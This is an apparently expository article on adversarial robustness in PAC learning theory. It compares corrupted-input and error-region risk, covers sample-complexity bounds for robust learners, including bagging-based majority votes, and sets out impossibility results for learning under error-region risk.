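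On 5% of clean inputs, the strong feature points to the wrong label. A classifier with a total error of 1% must get at least four fifths of these right, by following the weak features against the strong one. Suppose an adversary reverses the weak features on the other 95% of inputs. The strong and weak features now disagree in the same way, so the classifier follows the weak ones at least four fifths of the time and is wrong. It can be right on at most a fifth of the 95%, which is 19% of all inputs. To reach 19%, it must make all its clean errors where the strong feature is wrong, and it then gets none of the remaining 5% right under attack.

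A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. So there is a trade-off under R_C that more data cannot remove.

The most accurate classifier has an R_E of zero. This model has no labelling function, because the same features can occur with either label, but we can take c(z) to be the more probable label of z. After the attack, the weak features typically favour the opposite label by odds of tens of millions to one, while the strong feature favours the original label by at most 19 to 1. The attack therefore changes the more probable label of nearly every input. The classifier's predictions change in the same way, so they still match c. Its high R_C is another case of c itself having a high R_C when η is near 1.

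The trade-off still matters when we need the original label. If the adversary has only tampered with measurements of an object, y is still the object's correct label, and the strong feature predicts it better. But the theorem does not show that a classifier must give up accuracy to correctly predict the altered inputs' own labels.

*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) describes a related effect for perturbations in general. If a perturbation changes more than half of a classifier's answers, higher accuracy on clean inputs means lower accuracy on perturbed ones. With only two labels, each change makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right.

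It is harder to tell whether unstable labels explain the loss of accuracy in real image classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on full image datasets and found that accuracy on clean images fell as they trained against stronger adversaries. Yang and colleagues found that images of different classes are far apart, but this doesn't rule out unstable labels as the cause, because samples from the model above would also be far apart. With 10,000 weak features, even the closest two of 60,000 inputs would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, compared with the adversary's budget of 0.06.

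### Definitions in between

Several researchers have tried to define a risk that focuses on small changes, as R_C does, but doesn't penalise a classifier that labels every input correctly. According to *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022), the variety of definitions has already led to incorrect proofs in some theoretical papers.

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) counts an altered input z as an adversarial error only if z has the same true label as the original input x and the classifier is right about x but wrong about z. Mistakes on unaltered inputs count towards ordinary error instead. The true labelling function therefore has zero adversarial risk at any perturbation budget. If a learner minimises a weighted sum of ordinary error and this adversarial risk, the best classifier also has the lowest possible ordinary error, whatever the weight on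 robustness, so in this sense accuracy and robustness do not conflict.

They also show that the same holds for the usual corrupted-input definition if labels are stable around every input. If none of the most accurate classifiers has this stability, a large enough weight on robustness always makes the best solution less accurate than it could be.

They tested this by training linear classifiers on 100,000 examples from two squares whose nearest sides were 2 apart, with a random 30% of the labels wrong. The ordinary error stayed at 30%, the lowest possible, for budgets up to 1, but could rise above that for larger budgets.

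Even under their definition, training for ordinary accuracy does not guarantee low adversarial risk. They construct a linear classifier whose ordinary error is within 2 percentage points of the best possible but whose adversarial risk is at least 95%. The classifier is the correct rule with tiny weights added on many irrelevant features. An adversary who shifts all of those features slightly can change the classifier's answer without changing the true label.

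This definition avoids R_C's unfair penalty on the target function, but it never counts an altered input whose true label has changed, so it misses the errors that only R_E counts. The classifier that Find-S learned for a target of 20 variables therefore gets a nearly perfect score, although ten flips usually produce a string that it mislabels.

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also requires the true label to stay the same, but counts an input the classifier already gets wrong as a success for the adversary.

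A stricter condition comes from Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*. They suppose that the true label depends on a numerical score and require the attack to leave that score unchanged, as well as the label. For a half-space, the adversary may then move an input only parallel to the true boundary. If the learned hyperplane also passes through the origin and makes an angle θ with the true one, their formula for standard normal inputs becomes

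$$\Pr(\text{some allowed change alters the prediction})=2\Phi(b\sin\theta)-1.$$

This is zero when the classifier matches the truth (θ = 0). At an angle of 10 degrees, the classifier mislabels 5.6% of unaltered inputs, and an adversary with a budget of 1 can change its prediction on 14%. Without the restriction, the adversary could change its prediction on 68% at any angle. Vilucchio and colleagues note that their error measure is a lower bound on a classifier's vulnerability to attacks that preserve the label, because some of those attacks change the score. The usual R_C is an upper bound on that vulnerability.

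Chowdhury and Urner change the budget instead of the condition on labels. They argue that no single radius suits every input, because some inputs are far from any change of label and others are close to one. Their adaptive loss requires the classifier to give a single label throughout the largest ball around x on which the most accurate classifier does so. For a cutoff at 0.50, the radius is 0.04 at input 0.46 and 0.40 at input 0.90. The true classifier makes no additional errors under this loss.

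But this version penalizes small mistakes heavily. If the learner puts its cutoff at 0.52, the ball around 0.90 reaches down to 0.50 and so includes points that the learner mislabels. The same is true of every input above 0.52, and the learner already mislabels the inputs between 0.50 and 0.52. If inputs are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, a cutoff that is off by 0.02 therefore has a loss of 50%.

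Like R_E, all of these definitions need information about the true labels of points outside the training data. Suggala and colleagues suggest substituting a large pre-trained network for the true labelling function. Chowdhury and Urner estimate each training example's radius from the data, using at most half the distance to the nearest example with a different label, so that balls with different labels never overlap. If the nearest example with label 0 is at 0.48, the input 0.90 gets a radius of at most 0.21, and the cutoff at 0.52 passes because it lies outside the ball.

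A learner can then add random points from these balls to its training set, giving each the label of the example at the centre of its ball. Chowdhury and Urner prove that, if each input has only one possible label, adding these points does not reduce the ordinary accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier given enough examples. Such a classifier copies the label of the closest training point. Their bound on the number of examples needed grows faster than exponentially with the dimension, and it covers only the ordinary error, not the adaptive loss.

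## How many examples does corrupted-input risk require?

A learner can compute R_C on its own training set, so the obvious strategy is to pick the hypothesis in the class with the fewest corrupted-input errors there. This rule is called a robust empirical risk minimizer, or "minimizer" for short, and adversarial training approximates it in practice. The same strategy comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible sample complexity in ordinary learning, but under attack there are classes for which no number of examples makes it reliable. A majority vote over many minimizers solves this problem, and both 2026 results use one.

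### Counting patterns of failure

A low error on the training set tends to carry over to new inputs because a class with a small VC dimension cannot produce many different labellings. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label N inputs in at most (eN/d)^d ways, where e is about 2.718 and N is at least d. Lines in the plane have d = 3, so they can label 100 points in fewer than 750,000 of the roughly 10^30 possible ways. With so few labellings available, a bad classifier is unlikely to fit a large sample by luck.

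Under attack, the count that matters is a different one. An example is a success for h if h gives its label to every point in the ball, and a failure otherwise. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, defined the adversarial VC dimension as the size of the largest set of labelled examples on which the class can produce every pattern of successes and failures. Writing d_adv for this number, they proved that a minimizer needs at most on the order of

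$$\frac{d_{\mathrm{adv}}\log(d_{\mathrm{adv}}/\epsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

examples in the agnostic setting.

For half-spaces in n dimensions, d_adv is n + 1 under all the usual distances, the same as the ordinary VC dimension. Under attack, an input must also be more than b from the boundary to count as correctly classified, but this requirement does not let half-spaces produce every pattern on a larger set. So a minimizer is enough to learn half-spaces.

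For other classes, d_adv can be much larger than d. Let the inputs be points with whole-number coordinates, and let each hypothesis output 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. Then d = 1, because no hypothesis outputs 1 at two points. Now let the adversary change every coordinate by up to 1, and take the inputs (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both with label 0. The hypothesis that outputs 1 at (0, 0) fails on both, because the adversary can move either input there. The hypothesis for (0, 1) fails only on the first input, the one for (1, 0) only on the second, and the one for (1, 1) on neither. These are all four possible patterns of failure on two inputs, so d_adv is at least 2. The same construction in n dimensions gives a d_adv of at least n, while d stays at 1.

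If each ball contains at most k points, d_adv is bounded. The balls around m examples contain at most mk points, which the class can label in at most (emk/d)^d ways by Sauer's lemma, so it can produce all 2^m patterns only if m is at most of order d log k. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, originally proved a bound with k log k in place of log k. For strings of 100 bits and a budget of 2, k is 5,051, so k log k is about 43,000 and log k is about 8.5. Montasser credits a later version of their work with the logarithmic bound. For real-valued inputs, k is infinite and neither bound helps.

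### A class that no proper learner can learn

When each ball contains infinitely many points, all proper learners can fail, not just minimizers. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved this in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* for a class with d = 1 in the realizable setting.

A small version of the construction has three inputs, all with label 1 and too far apart for their balls to overlap. The class has three hypotheses, one for each input. Each hypothesis outputs 1 everywhere except at one point near its input, so it fails under attack only on that input. The distribution is uniform over two of the three inputs, and the hypothesis that fails on the third has an R_C of zero. After seeing one example, the learner can rule out the hypothesis that fails on that input, but it has no information about which of the other two inputs can occur. Half the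 time it picks the wrong hypothesis, which has an R_C of 1/2.

The full version has 3m inputs and one hypothesis for each way of choosing m of them. Each hypothesis outputs 0 at one point near each of its chosen inputs and 1 everywhere else, and no two hypotheses output 0 at the same point. This keeps d at 1, because if one hypothesis labels two points 0 and 0, every other hypothesis labels both 1, so none can label them 0 and 1.

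The distribution is uniform over 2m of the 3m inputs. After m examples, at least 2m inputs remain unseen, and at least half of those are in the distribution's support. A proper learner must output a hypothesis that fails on m inputs, and it does best by choosing m unseen ones. On average, at least m/2 of these are in the support, so the expected R_C is at least 1/4. R_C exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

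A sample much larger than m would reveal this distribution, so Montasser and colleagues combined infinitely many copies of the construction, one for each m, into a single class that still has d = 1. Hypotheses from one copy mislabel the inputs of all the others, so they are no use there. Every sample size is too small for some copy. Without an adversary, the same problem is trivial, because every hypothesis in a copy labels all of that copy's inputs correctly.

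An improper learner can easily avoid this problem by taking a majority vote over any three hypotheses in a copy. Each hypothesis outputs 0 at some points near the copy's inputs, but no two do so at the same point, so the vote correctly outputs 1 throughout all of the copy's balls.

### A vote with an exponential bound

Montasser and colleagues also gave an improper learner for every class with a finite VC dimension. It replaces each training example with all the points in its ball, giving them the example's label. It then uses boosting to train hypotheses one after another, giving more weight to points that earlier hypotheses misclassified, until a majority vote of the hypotheses is correct at every point of every ball.

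Each hypothesis in the vote comes from running a minimizer on only about d of the training examples, so a vote among few hypotheses depends on few examples. If a classifier depends on few examples but is right on all the others, its accuracy on them is unlikely to be luck. The sample complexity therefore depends on how many hypotheses the vote needs.

That number is on the order of the dual VC dimension, d*, which swaps the roles of inputs and hypotheses. It is the size of the largest set of hypotheses whose outputs take every combination of 0s and 1s as the input varies. For lines in the plane, d* is 2, because two lines can cut the plane into four regions but three lines cannot cut it into eight. For half-spaces in general, d* is at most of the same order as d. For an arbitrary class, d* is only guaranteed to be below 2^(d+1), and some classes reach 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 when d =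 10.

The resulting bound for the realizable setting is of order

$$\frac{d\,d^*}{\epsilon}\log\frac{d\,d^*}{\epsilon}+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

So every class learnable without an adversary is also learnable under R_C, but the bound on the number of examples can be exponential in d. Montasser and colleagues left open whether the bound could be linear in d.

### The bounds of 2026

Montasser answered the question in August 2026 with bagging, a technique Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. A bagging learner trains the same algorithm on many random resamples of its data and takes a majority vote. Montasser's learner uses a minimizer as the algorithm. For each vote, it picks a random length t between a quarter of the sample and nearly all of it, then draws t examples with replacement from the first t. In the realizable setting, it needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, the same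 as for ordinary learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri independently proved the same bound and published it in September.

They also proved the optimal rate for the agnostic setting. If R* is the lowest R_C in the class, their learner satisfies

$$R_C\le R^*+C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*(d+\log(1/\delta))}{m}}+\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{m}\right)$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is a constant that does not depend on the problem. When R* is zero, the square root vanishes and the realizable bound remains. In the worst case, the learner needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples to come within ε of R*, however large R* itself may be. Montasser's agnostic bound has an additional factor of log² m inside the square root.

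The table leaves out the terms in δ.

| Result | Learner | Realizable setting | Agnostic setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cullina and colleagues | minimizer | – | d_adv/ε², times a log factor |
| Attias and colleagues | mixture of hypotheses | – | d k log k/ε² |
| Montasser and colleagues | boosting | d d*/ε, times a log factor | d d*/ε², times log factors |
| Montasser | bagging | d/ε | d/ε², times log factors |
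| Hanneke and Shaeiri | binomial bagging | d/ε | d/ε² |

The two 2026 results hold even for infinite sets of perturbations, as long as the learner knows them. No learner can improve on the last row for all adversaries at once, because the problem becomes ordinary learning when the adversary's budget is zero.

Some adversaries make learning easier, though. Suppose the adversary can turn any input into any other. Then every non-constant function has an R_C of 1, so in the realizable setting all examples must have the same label. One example is therefore enough to learn even the class of all functions, whose VC dimension is infinite.

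### Why a vote is harder to attack

An adversary that faces a single hypothesis can inspect it and move the input to a point where it is wrong. In the class on which proper learners fail, a large share of the balls contain such a point. To defeat a majority vote, the adversary needs one point where at least half of the hypotheses are wrong.

To use this difference, Montasser defines φ(x) for each input x as the point in the ball where minimizers trained on random samples err most often. This choice doesn't depend on any particular sample, so φ is fixed before the learner sees its data. For a fixed φ, the functions that map x to h(φ(x)) form a class with a VC dimension of at most d, so ordinary learning theory applies. A recent theorem bounds the average *squared* fraction of minimizers that err at φ(x) by a constant times d/m. The probability that at least half of them err is therefore also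 at most a constant times d/m.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof uses only counting and Sauer's lemma. Their learner, binomial bagging, trains a minimizer on every subset of the sample, including the empty one, and labels a new input by majority vote over all the hypotheses. A sample of three examples has 8 subsets, so 8 hypotheses vote. The vote can also be described as flipping a fair coin for each example, keeping the example if the coin lands heads, and averaging over all possible outcomes. The number of examples kept has a binomial distribution, which gives the method its name.

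### At most 60d mistakes

Hanneke and Shaeiri consider any m examples on which some hypothesis in the class has no corrupted-input errors. For each example, they apply binomial bagging to the other m − 1 and check whether the resulting vote fails under attack on the example left out. They prove that the number of failures, q, is at most 60d, however large m is.

For each failure i, fix a point z_i in the ball around x_i where the vote was wrong. For a subset A of the sample, let h_A be the hypothesis that the minimizer returns on A.

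The proof depends on one observation. Some hypothesis has no corrupted-input errors on the whole sample, so h_A has none on A. If A contains example i, then h_A gives the correct label throughout the ball around x_i, including at z_i. So h_A can be wrong at z_i only if A omits example i. (Under error-region risk this step breaks down, because the label of x_i does not determine the correct labels of its neighbours.)

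**Many subsets make many errors.** Half of all 2^m subsets omit example i, and these are exactly the subsets that voted when example i was left out. The vote was wrong at z_i, so at least half of them, or a quarter of all subsets, were wrong there. This holds for each of the q failures, so h_A is wrong at an average of at least q/4 of the chosen points.

Let g be the fraction of subsets whose hypothesis is wrong at q/5 or more of these points. Those hypotheses are wrong at no more than q points each, and the others at fewer than q/5, so

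$$\frac q4\le g\,q+(1-g)\frac q5.$$

This gives g ≥ 1/16.

**Few subsets can make the same errors.** By Sauer's lemma, the hypotheses in the class can produce at most M = (eq/d)^d different patterns of right and wrong answers at the q chosen points, if q is at least d. The 2^m/16 or more subsets from the first step share these patterns among them, so at least 2^m/(16M) subsets have the same one. It contains at least q/5 errors. By the observation above, each of these subsets omits every example where the pattern has an error. But only 2^(m − q/5) subsets, at most, omit q/5 or more particular examples. Therefore

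$$\frac{2^m}{16M}\le 2^{m-q/5},\qquad\text{or}\qquad 2^{q/5}\le 16\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^d.$$

The left side grows exponentially with q, while the right side grows only like a power of q. At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16 × 163^d. For d = 1, the two sides are 4,096 and roughly 2,610, and the gap widens for larger d. The inequality is therefore false at q = 60d and for every larger q, which proves the bound.

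The argument doesn't use the number of points in a ball. It applies Sauer's lemma to q points, one per failure, which are the same for every hypothesis. In the count used for the adversarial VC dimension, the adversary could choose a different point for each hypothesis, which is how a class with d = 1 could produce every pattern of failures.

### From left-out examples to a guarantee

A new input can be treated like an example left out of training. If the m examples are drawn independently from one distribution, each is equally likely to be among the 60d failures, so the expected R_C after training on m − 1 examples is at most 60d/m. For lines in the plane, this bound shows that 18,000 examples are enough for an expected R_C of 1%. The constant 60 is not tight, since for large d the same inequality already fails at about 33d.

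A PAC guarantee must hold with probability 1 − δ, and a bound on the average risk doesn't ensure that. For example, an average risk of 1% is possible even with a 10% chance that the risk is 10%. To get a guarantee that does hold with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri apply binomial bagging to the first t examples for every t from about m/4 to m − 1, then take a majority vote over the resulting classifiers. The technique comes from earlier work on ordinary learning.

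We can test each of these classifiers on the next example in the sample. The classifier has not seen that example, so the total number of failures in these tests is a good estimate of the sum of the classifiers' risks. We can also bound this total. Each of the first t + 1 examples is equally likely to come last, so the last one is a failure with probability at most 60d/(t + 1). Summing these bounds from t = m/4 to m gives about 60d ln 4, or 83d. Chance fluctuations add a term of order log(1/δ). Dividing by the number of classifiers, about 3m/4, shows that their average risk is of order (d + log(1/δ))/m.

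If the final vote is wrong at some point in a ball, at least half of the classifiers are wrong at that point. The R_C of the vote is therefore at most twice the classifiers' average R_C.

In the agnostic setting, that factor of two is a problem. If the best hypothesis has an R_C of 10%, a guarantee of 20% is not close to that. Keeping an example also no longer ensures that h_A is right about it. Hanneke and Shaeiri deal with the second problem by comparing h_A with the best hypothesis for the whole sample, which cannot have fewer errors on A than h_A. To avoid the factor of two, their learner chooses a cutoff from the data instead of rounding the votes at one half. It uses the first two thirds of the sample to compute the average share of votes for label 1 at each input, and the last third to choose the cutoff above which it answers 1.

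The vote usually lies outside the class, but some classes still allow a proper learner. Suppose that for any finite collection of hypotheses, the class has a member that agrees with the majority wherever fewer than a fraction 1/K of the collection dissents. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that a proper learner then needs at most on the order of (K d log K + log(1/δ))/ε examples. No finite K works for the class that no proper learner can learn.

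### What the vote costs to compute

With 100 examples, exact binomial bagging would call the minimizer about 10^30 times. A learner can instead choose subsets at random, but it needs enough of them to approximate the full vote at every input at once, because the adversary will look for the input where the approximation is worst. Treating the hypotheses as data points and the inputs as functions on them makes this an ordinary sampling problem with VC dimension d*, so on the order of d* random subsets are enough to approximate one vote. Montasser's learner needs on the order of d* + log(1/δ) calls in total.

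The 2019 learner needed on the order of m^d calls, and its boosting steps had to run one after another. The calls in both new methods are independent, so they can run in parallel.

Montasser also proved that the dependence on d* is unavoidable for learners that can access the class only through a minimizer. For every d and every sample size, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes at most d* − 1 calls to the minimizer can have R_C above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. In ordinary learning, a vote over three calls is enough to achieve the optimal rate for any class.

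In the construction behind this result, each input has a main label and a list of at most B = 2^d − 1 hypotheses that are exceptions. The exceptions output the opposite of the main label, and all other hypotheses output the main label. If the learner has obtained 2B hypotheses, they can be split into halves P and Q. One input has main label 1 and the exceptions P, and another has main label 0 and the exceptions Q. The hypotheses in P output 0 at both inputs, and those in Q output 1 at both, so none of the 2B hypotheses distinguishes the two inputs.

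The target hypothesis labels the first input 1 and the second 0. It is almost certainly not among the 2B hypotheses, because the class is so large that very many hypotheses fit the sample. The inputs' names are also shuffled at random, so the learner has to guess which of the two is which, and it fails about half the time. With d* = 2B + 1 hypotheses, no such split exists, because one of the two lists would be too long.

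In the worst case, then, robustness requires extra computation rather than extra data. The extra computation can be exponential in d, although for half-spaces it is only linear. Both results also assume a minimizer that always finds the best hypothesis in the class, which adversarial training of a neural network does not guarantee.

### A model in which robustness needs more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) appears to contradict all this. It describes a problem in which one example is enough for ordinary learning, while robust learning needs a number that grows with the dimension. The paper uses the risk R_C, and its lower bound holds for every learner, proper or improper.

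In their model, the two labels are equally likely. An input has n coordinates, each the sum of a mean and independent normal noise. The means form a vector θ for the first label and −θ for the second. The entries of θ have a typical size of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of order n^(1/4), which is on the order of 10 for 10,000 coordinates. The coordinates are informative only in combination, like the weak features in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. A learner can use the coordinates of a single example as weights, reversing their signs if the example has the second label, and label new inputs by the sign of the weighted sum. With high probability, the resulting classifier has an ordinary error of at most 1%.

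An adversary who changes every coordinate by up to b can shift the weighted sum by b times the total size of the weights. Weights learned from one example are mostly noise, so the shift is of order b n^(5/4), while the weighted sum is of order n. The attack therefore succeeds once b is well above n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 coordinates. Averaging over N examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of √N. To resist a given b, the learner must reduce this noise to about 1/b, which takes on the order of b²√n examples.

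Schmidt and colleagues prove that this number is enough to get R_C down to 1% for budgets up to 1/4, and that it is nearly necessary. With fewer than a constant times b²√n/log n examples, the expected R_C of any learner is at least (1 − 1/n)/2, practically no better than always giving the same answer. With so few examples, the learner's best estimate of θ has only small entries, so the adversary can subtract this estimate from inputs with the first label and add it to inputs with the second. The learner then cannot distinguish the two kinds of input.

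The two results are consistent because they address different questions. Schmidt and colleagues fix the type of distribution and compare the two kinds of learning on it. The 2026 theorems compare the *largest* number of examples that any distribution can require. For half-spaces (d = n + 1) and a fixed target error, the orders of magnitude are as follows.

| | Gaussian model | Worst distribution |
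|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 1 | n |
| Learning under R_C | b²√n, or less by up to a factor of log n | n |

With a million coordinates, √n is 1,000, so robustness can raise the requirement in the Gaussian model from one example to the order of b² × 1,000. That is still far below the order of a million examples that half-spaces require in the worst case. An adversary changes this worst-case requirement by at most a constant factor, but a learner with just enough data for ordinary accuracy on a particular problem may still need more for robustness.

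The need for extra examples can also disappear after a small change in the data distribution. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is either −1 or +1, and each matches the label's pattern slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for ordinary learning, while a robust linear classifier needs on the order of √n examples, up to a log factor, against an attack of the relevant size. But a learner that first rounds each coordinate to −1 or +1 undoes every change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust learning too. Schmidt and colleagues suggest this is why networks do well on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. Adding a rounding layer to a network let robust training on MNIST work with far fewer examples but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

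On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network correctly classified almost all of its training images under attack, but only 47% of test images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%. A shortage of data, as in the Gaussian model, could explain this gap. So could the weakness of relying on a single hypothesis, as in the class that no proper learner can learn. In 2019, Montasser and colleagues left open whether any practical type of neural network has that weakness. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether a vote over several adversarially trained networks would narrow the gap.

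## Can any class be learned under error-region risk for every input distribution?

Under R_C, a learner can come close to the best hypothesis in any class of finite VC dimension, whatever the distribution, but under R_E this is possible for almost no class. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that when inputs are n-bit strings and the adversary may flip only one bit, the only classes a learner can efficiently learn for every distribution are those they call trivial. A trivial class contains either one function or two that give opposite labels to every string.

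One example is enough to learn a trivial class, because two functions that differ everywhere also differ on that example. If the class is parity and its negation, the learner identifies the target exactly and has an error-region risk (R_E) of zero, even though the target's own corrupted-input risk (R_C) is 1.

### Two concepts that no sample can tell apart

The simplest class that fails has two concepts, one that outputs the first bit of the string and one that outputs the second. Suppose the first two bits are both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and the remaining bits are independent fair coin flips. The two concepts then give the same label to every input that can occur, so a learner can't tell which one is the target even from an infinite sample.

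In ordinary learning this is harmless, since either concept has zero error. But an adversary can flip the first bit of 00110 to get 10110, which the first concept labels 1 and the second labels 0. The same flip works on every input. If the learner outputs the first concept and the target is the second, its classifier makes no ordinary errors but has an R_E of 1.

| Hypothesis | Ordinary error | R_E if the target is the first bit | R_E if the target is the second bit | R_C for either target |
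|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First bit if the third bit is 0, otherwise second bit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 only if the first two bits are both 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The hypothesis in the third row follows the right bit on half of the inputs, whichever concept is the target, so its R_E is always 1/2. No learner can guarantee a lower R_E for both targets.

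### The triangle inequality

The proof uses a general fact about R_E. For any two concepts c₁ and c₂, any hypothesis h and any distribution,

$$R_E(c_1,c_2)\le R_E(h,c_1)+R_E(h,c_2).$$

If an input x counts towards the left side, the ball around x contains a point z where c₁ and c₂ give different labels. Whatever label h gives z, it differs from the label given by c₁ or c₂, so x also counts towards at least one of the risks on the right. Taking probabilities over x gives the inequality.

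In the two-bit example the left side is 1, so the two risks on the right add up to at least 1. The learner sees the same labels under both targets, so it cannot adapt h to the true one. If a fair coin flip picks the target, the expected R_E is at least 1/2, so it is at least 1/2 for at least one of the two targets. No h has R_E below 1/2 for both targets, so for at least one of them the learner has R_E of 1/2 or more with probability at least 1/2. The PAC requirement therefore fails at every sample size when ε and δ are both below 1/2.

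An improper learner does no better, because the inequality holds for every function h. Unlimited computing power doesn't help either, because the learner is missing a single fact, the true label of a string such as 10110. Asking for that label would be enough, but random examples never supply it.

R_C does not obey the same inequality. Let c₁ and c₂ both be the conjunction of five bits, under the uniform distribution. The left side is then the R_C of the conjunction measured against itself, which is 0.188. If h is the constant 0, each term on the right is only 0.031.

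### From two bits to every class

The same argument works for any non-trivial class, because such a class always contains two concepts that agree on some string and disagree on another. If the class has only two concepts, this follows from the definition of non-trivial. If it has three or more, at least two of them give the same label to any chosen string, and since they are different concepts, they disagree on another string.

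A string where the two concepts agree can be changed, one bit at a time, into a string where they disagree. At some step, agreement turns into disagreement. Let z be the string just before that step, so the concepts agree at z but disagree at one of its neighbours.

A distribution that always produces z completes the proof. Every training example is then z, with the same label under both concepts. The adversary can move z to the neighbour where the concepts disagree, so R_E(c₁, c₂) is 1, and by the triangle inequality any learner has an expected R_E of at least 1/2 for one of the two targets. A larger budget gives the adversary more options, so the result holds for every budget of at least one flip.

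Gourdeau and colleagues note that a similar argument works for real-valued inputs. With a budget b, we can move from a point of agreement to a point of disagreement in steps no longer than b, and put all the probability on the last point of agreement. Thresholds on a line therefore can't be learned for every distribution either. For thresholds, the distribution needn't be extreme, since R_E already stayed above 0.10 under the uniform distribution.

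### A distribution that can produce every string

Gourdeau and colleagues prove the theorem with a less extreme distribution, in which every string has positive probability. They call a bit relevant if at least one of the two concepts depends on it. Each relevant bit independently matches the corresponding bit of z with probability 1 − γ, where γ is tiny. The other bits are fair coin flips. (The paper writes η for γ, but here η already stands for the unstable mass.)

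An input that matches z on all the relevant bits behaves just like z. Both concepts give it the same label, and one flip makes them disagree. There are at most n relevant bits, so a random input is of this kind with probability at least (1 − γ)^n, and therefore

$$R_E(c_1,c_2)\ge(1-\gamma)^n.$$

All m training examples are of this kind with probability at least (1 − γ)^(nm). When that happens, the sample gives no information about which concept is the target. If a coin flip decides the target, the triangle inequality gives

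$$\text{expected } R_E\ \ge\ \tfrac12(1-\gamma)^{n(m+1)}.$$

With 100 bits, a million examples and γ equal to one in ten billion, the right side is 0.495. Either concept would give the learner an ordinary error of at most one in a hundred million, but under R_E the learner does hardly better than if it chose between them by coin flip.

Gourdeau and colleagues let γ shrink faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in n, for example as 2^(−n). For any sample size m that is polynomial in n, the bound approaches 1/2 as n grows.

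### What "efficiently" adds

In the theorem, efficiency refers to the number of examples rather than to running time, the usual measure in computer science. To learn a class efficiently, a learner must reach its goal with a number of examples at most polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the target's description.

This understates the theorem, because it seems to leave open whether a larger sample would be enough. Gourdeau states in the 2023 thesis that non-trivial classes remain unlearnable even with infinitely many examples. The distribution that always produces z shows this directly.

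If every string has positive probability, a learner can identify the target from an infinite sample, because every string eventually appears. With the first-bit and second-bit concepts, it can do so as soon as it sees an example whose first two bits differ. If γ is one in ten billion and z starts with 00, this takes about five billion examples on average.

But a distribution-free guarantee has to fix the sample size before anyone chooses the distribution, and any fixed size is insufficient when γ is small enough. So no sample size works for every distribution, even if we only allow distributions that can produce every string.

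### What the guarantee under R_C promises here

The theorems of Hanneke and Shaeiri and Montasser also hold for every distribution, so they cover the two-bit example. Both concepts in the class have an R_C of 1 there, because the adversary can always flip the bit that each one depends on. Since neither has an R_C of zero, the realizable guarantee does not apply. The agnostic guarantee only bounds R_C by 1 + ε, which every function satisfies.

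The guarantee becomes informative if we add the hypothesis from the last row of the table, which outputs 1 only if the first two bits are both 1. Its R_C is 1/2, the lowest possible value, because the adversary can turn both 00110 and 11110, which have opposite labels, into 10110. The learner can now achieve an R_C within ε of 1/2, but the added hypothesis has an R_E of 1, the maximum, for both targets.

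Suppose there is a third copy of the bit, so that the first three bits are always equal, and the class contains the three concepts that each read one of them, plus the majority vote of the three. One flip cannot change the majority, so the vote has an R_C of zero whichever concept is the target. By the R_C guarantee, a learner can therefore get its R_C as low as it likes. The third copy does not help under R_E, because the concepts that read the first and second bits still look identical on every sample, and one flip still makes them disagree. If the target is the first bit, the majority vote has an R_E of 1, since flipping that bit changes the true label but not the vote.

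Gourdeau and colleagues show that if R_E is close enough to zero, h must equal c at every string within distance b of one that can occur. This is because a single mistake at z makes every input in the ball around z count as an error, so R_E is at least the probability of that ball. A sufficiently low R_C also determines h's values at these nearby strings, but those values are the original inputs' labels, which the training examples contain.

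This is also why the 2019 learner of Montasser and colleagues, which copies each training label to the whole ball around its input, doesn't carry over to R_E. In the two-bit example, if the input 00110 has label 0, the learner also gives label 0 to 10110 and 01110, and one of those two labels is wrong under either target.

### Should impossible inputs count?

In the two-bit example, the adversary wins by producing a string that never occurs naturally, and it seems unfair to count the resulting error against the classifier. Gourdeau objects in the thesis that if one feature is a copy of another, an input in which they differ may not be a meaningful instance of the problem, and it is unclear how to measure robustness on it.

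Other papers address similar concerns in their definitions. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the true labelling function an extra value for irrelevant or nonsensical inputs. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* considers only perturbations that keep the input inside its domain. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) still uses a loss based on c(z), but warns that z may lie outside the natural data, where its true label may be unavailable.

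The example no longer works if the adversary may only produce strings whose first two bits are equal. The two concepts agree on all of those strings, so a learner that outputs either one has an R_E of zero.

Whether this restriction is justified depends on why the bits are equal. If a form asks for the same fact twice, a record with two different answers is a mistake and has no true label. But suppose one bit records whether a customer owns a car, the other records whether they have a driving licence, and every customer so far had both or neither. A record of a customer with a licence and no car is valid and has a true label, which depends on which of the two facts matters. The training data look the same in both cases, so a learner can't use them to tell whether the restriction is justified.

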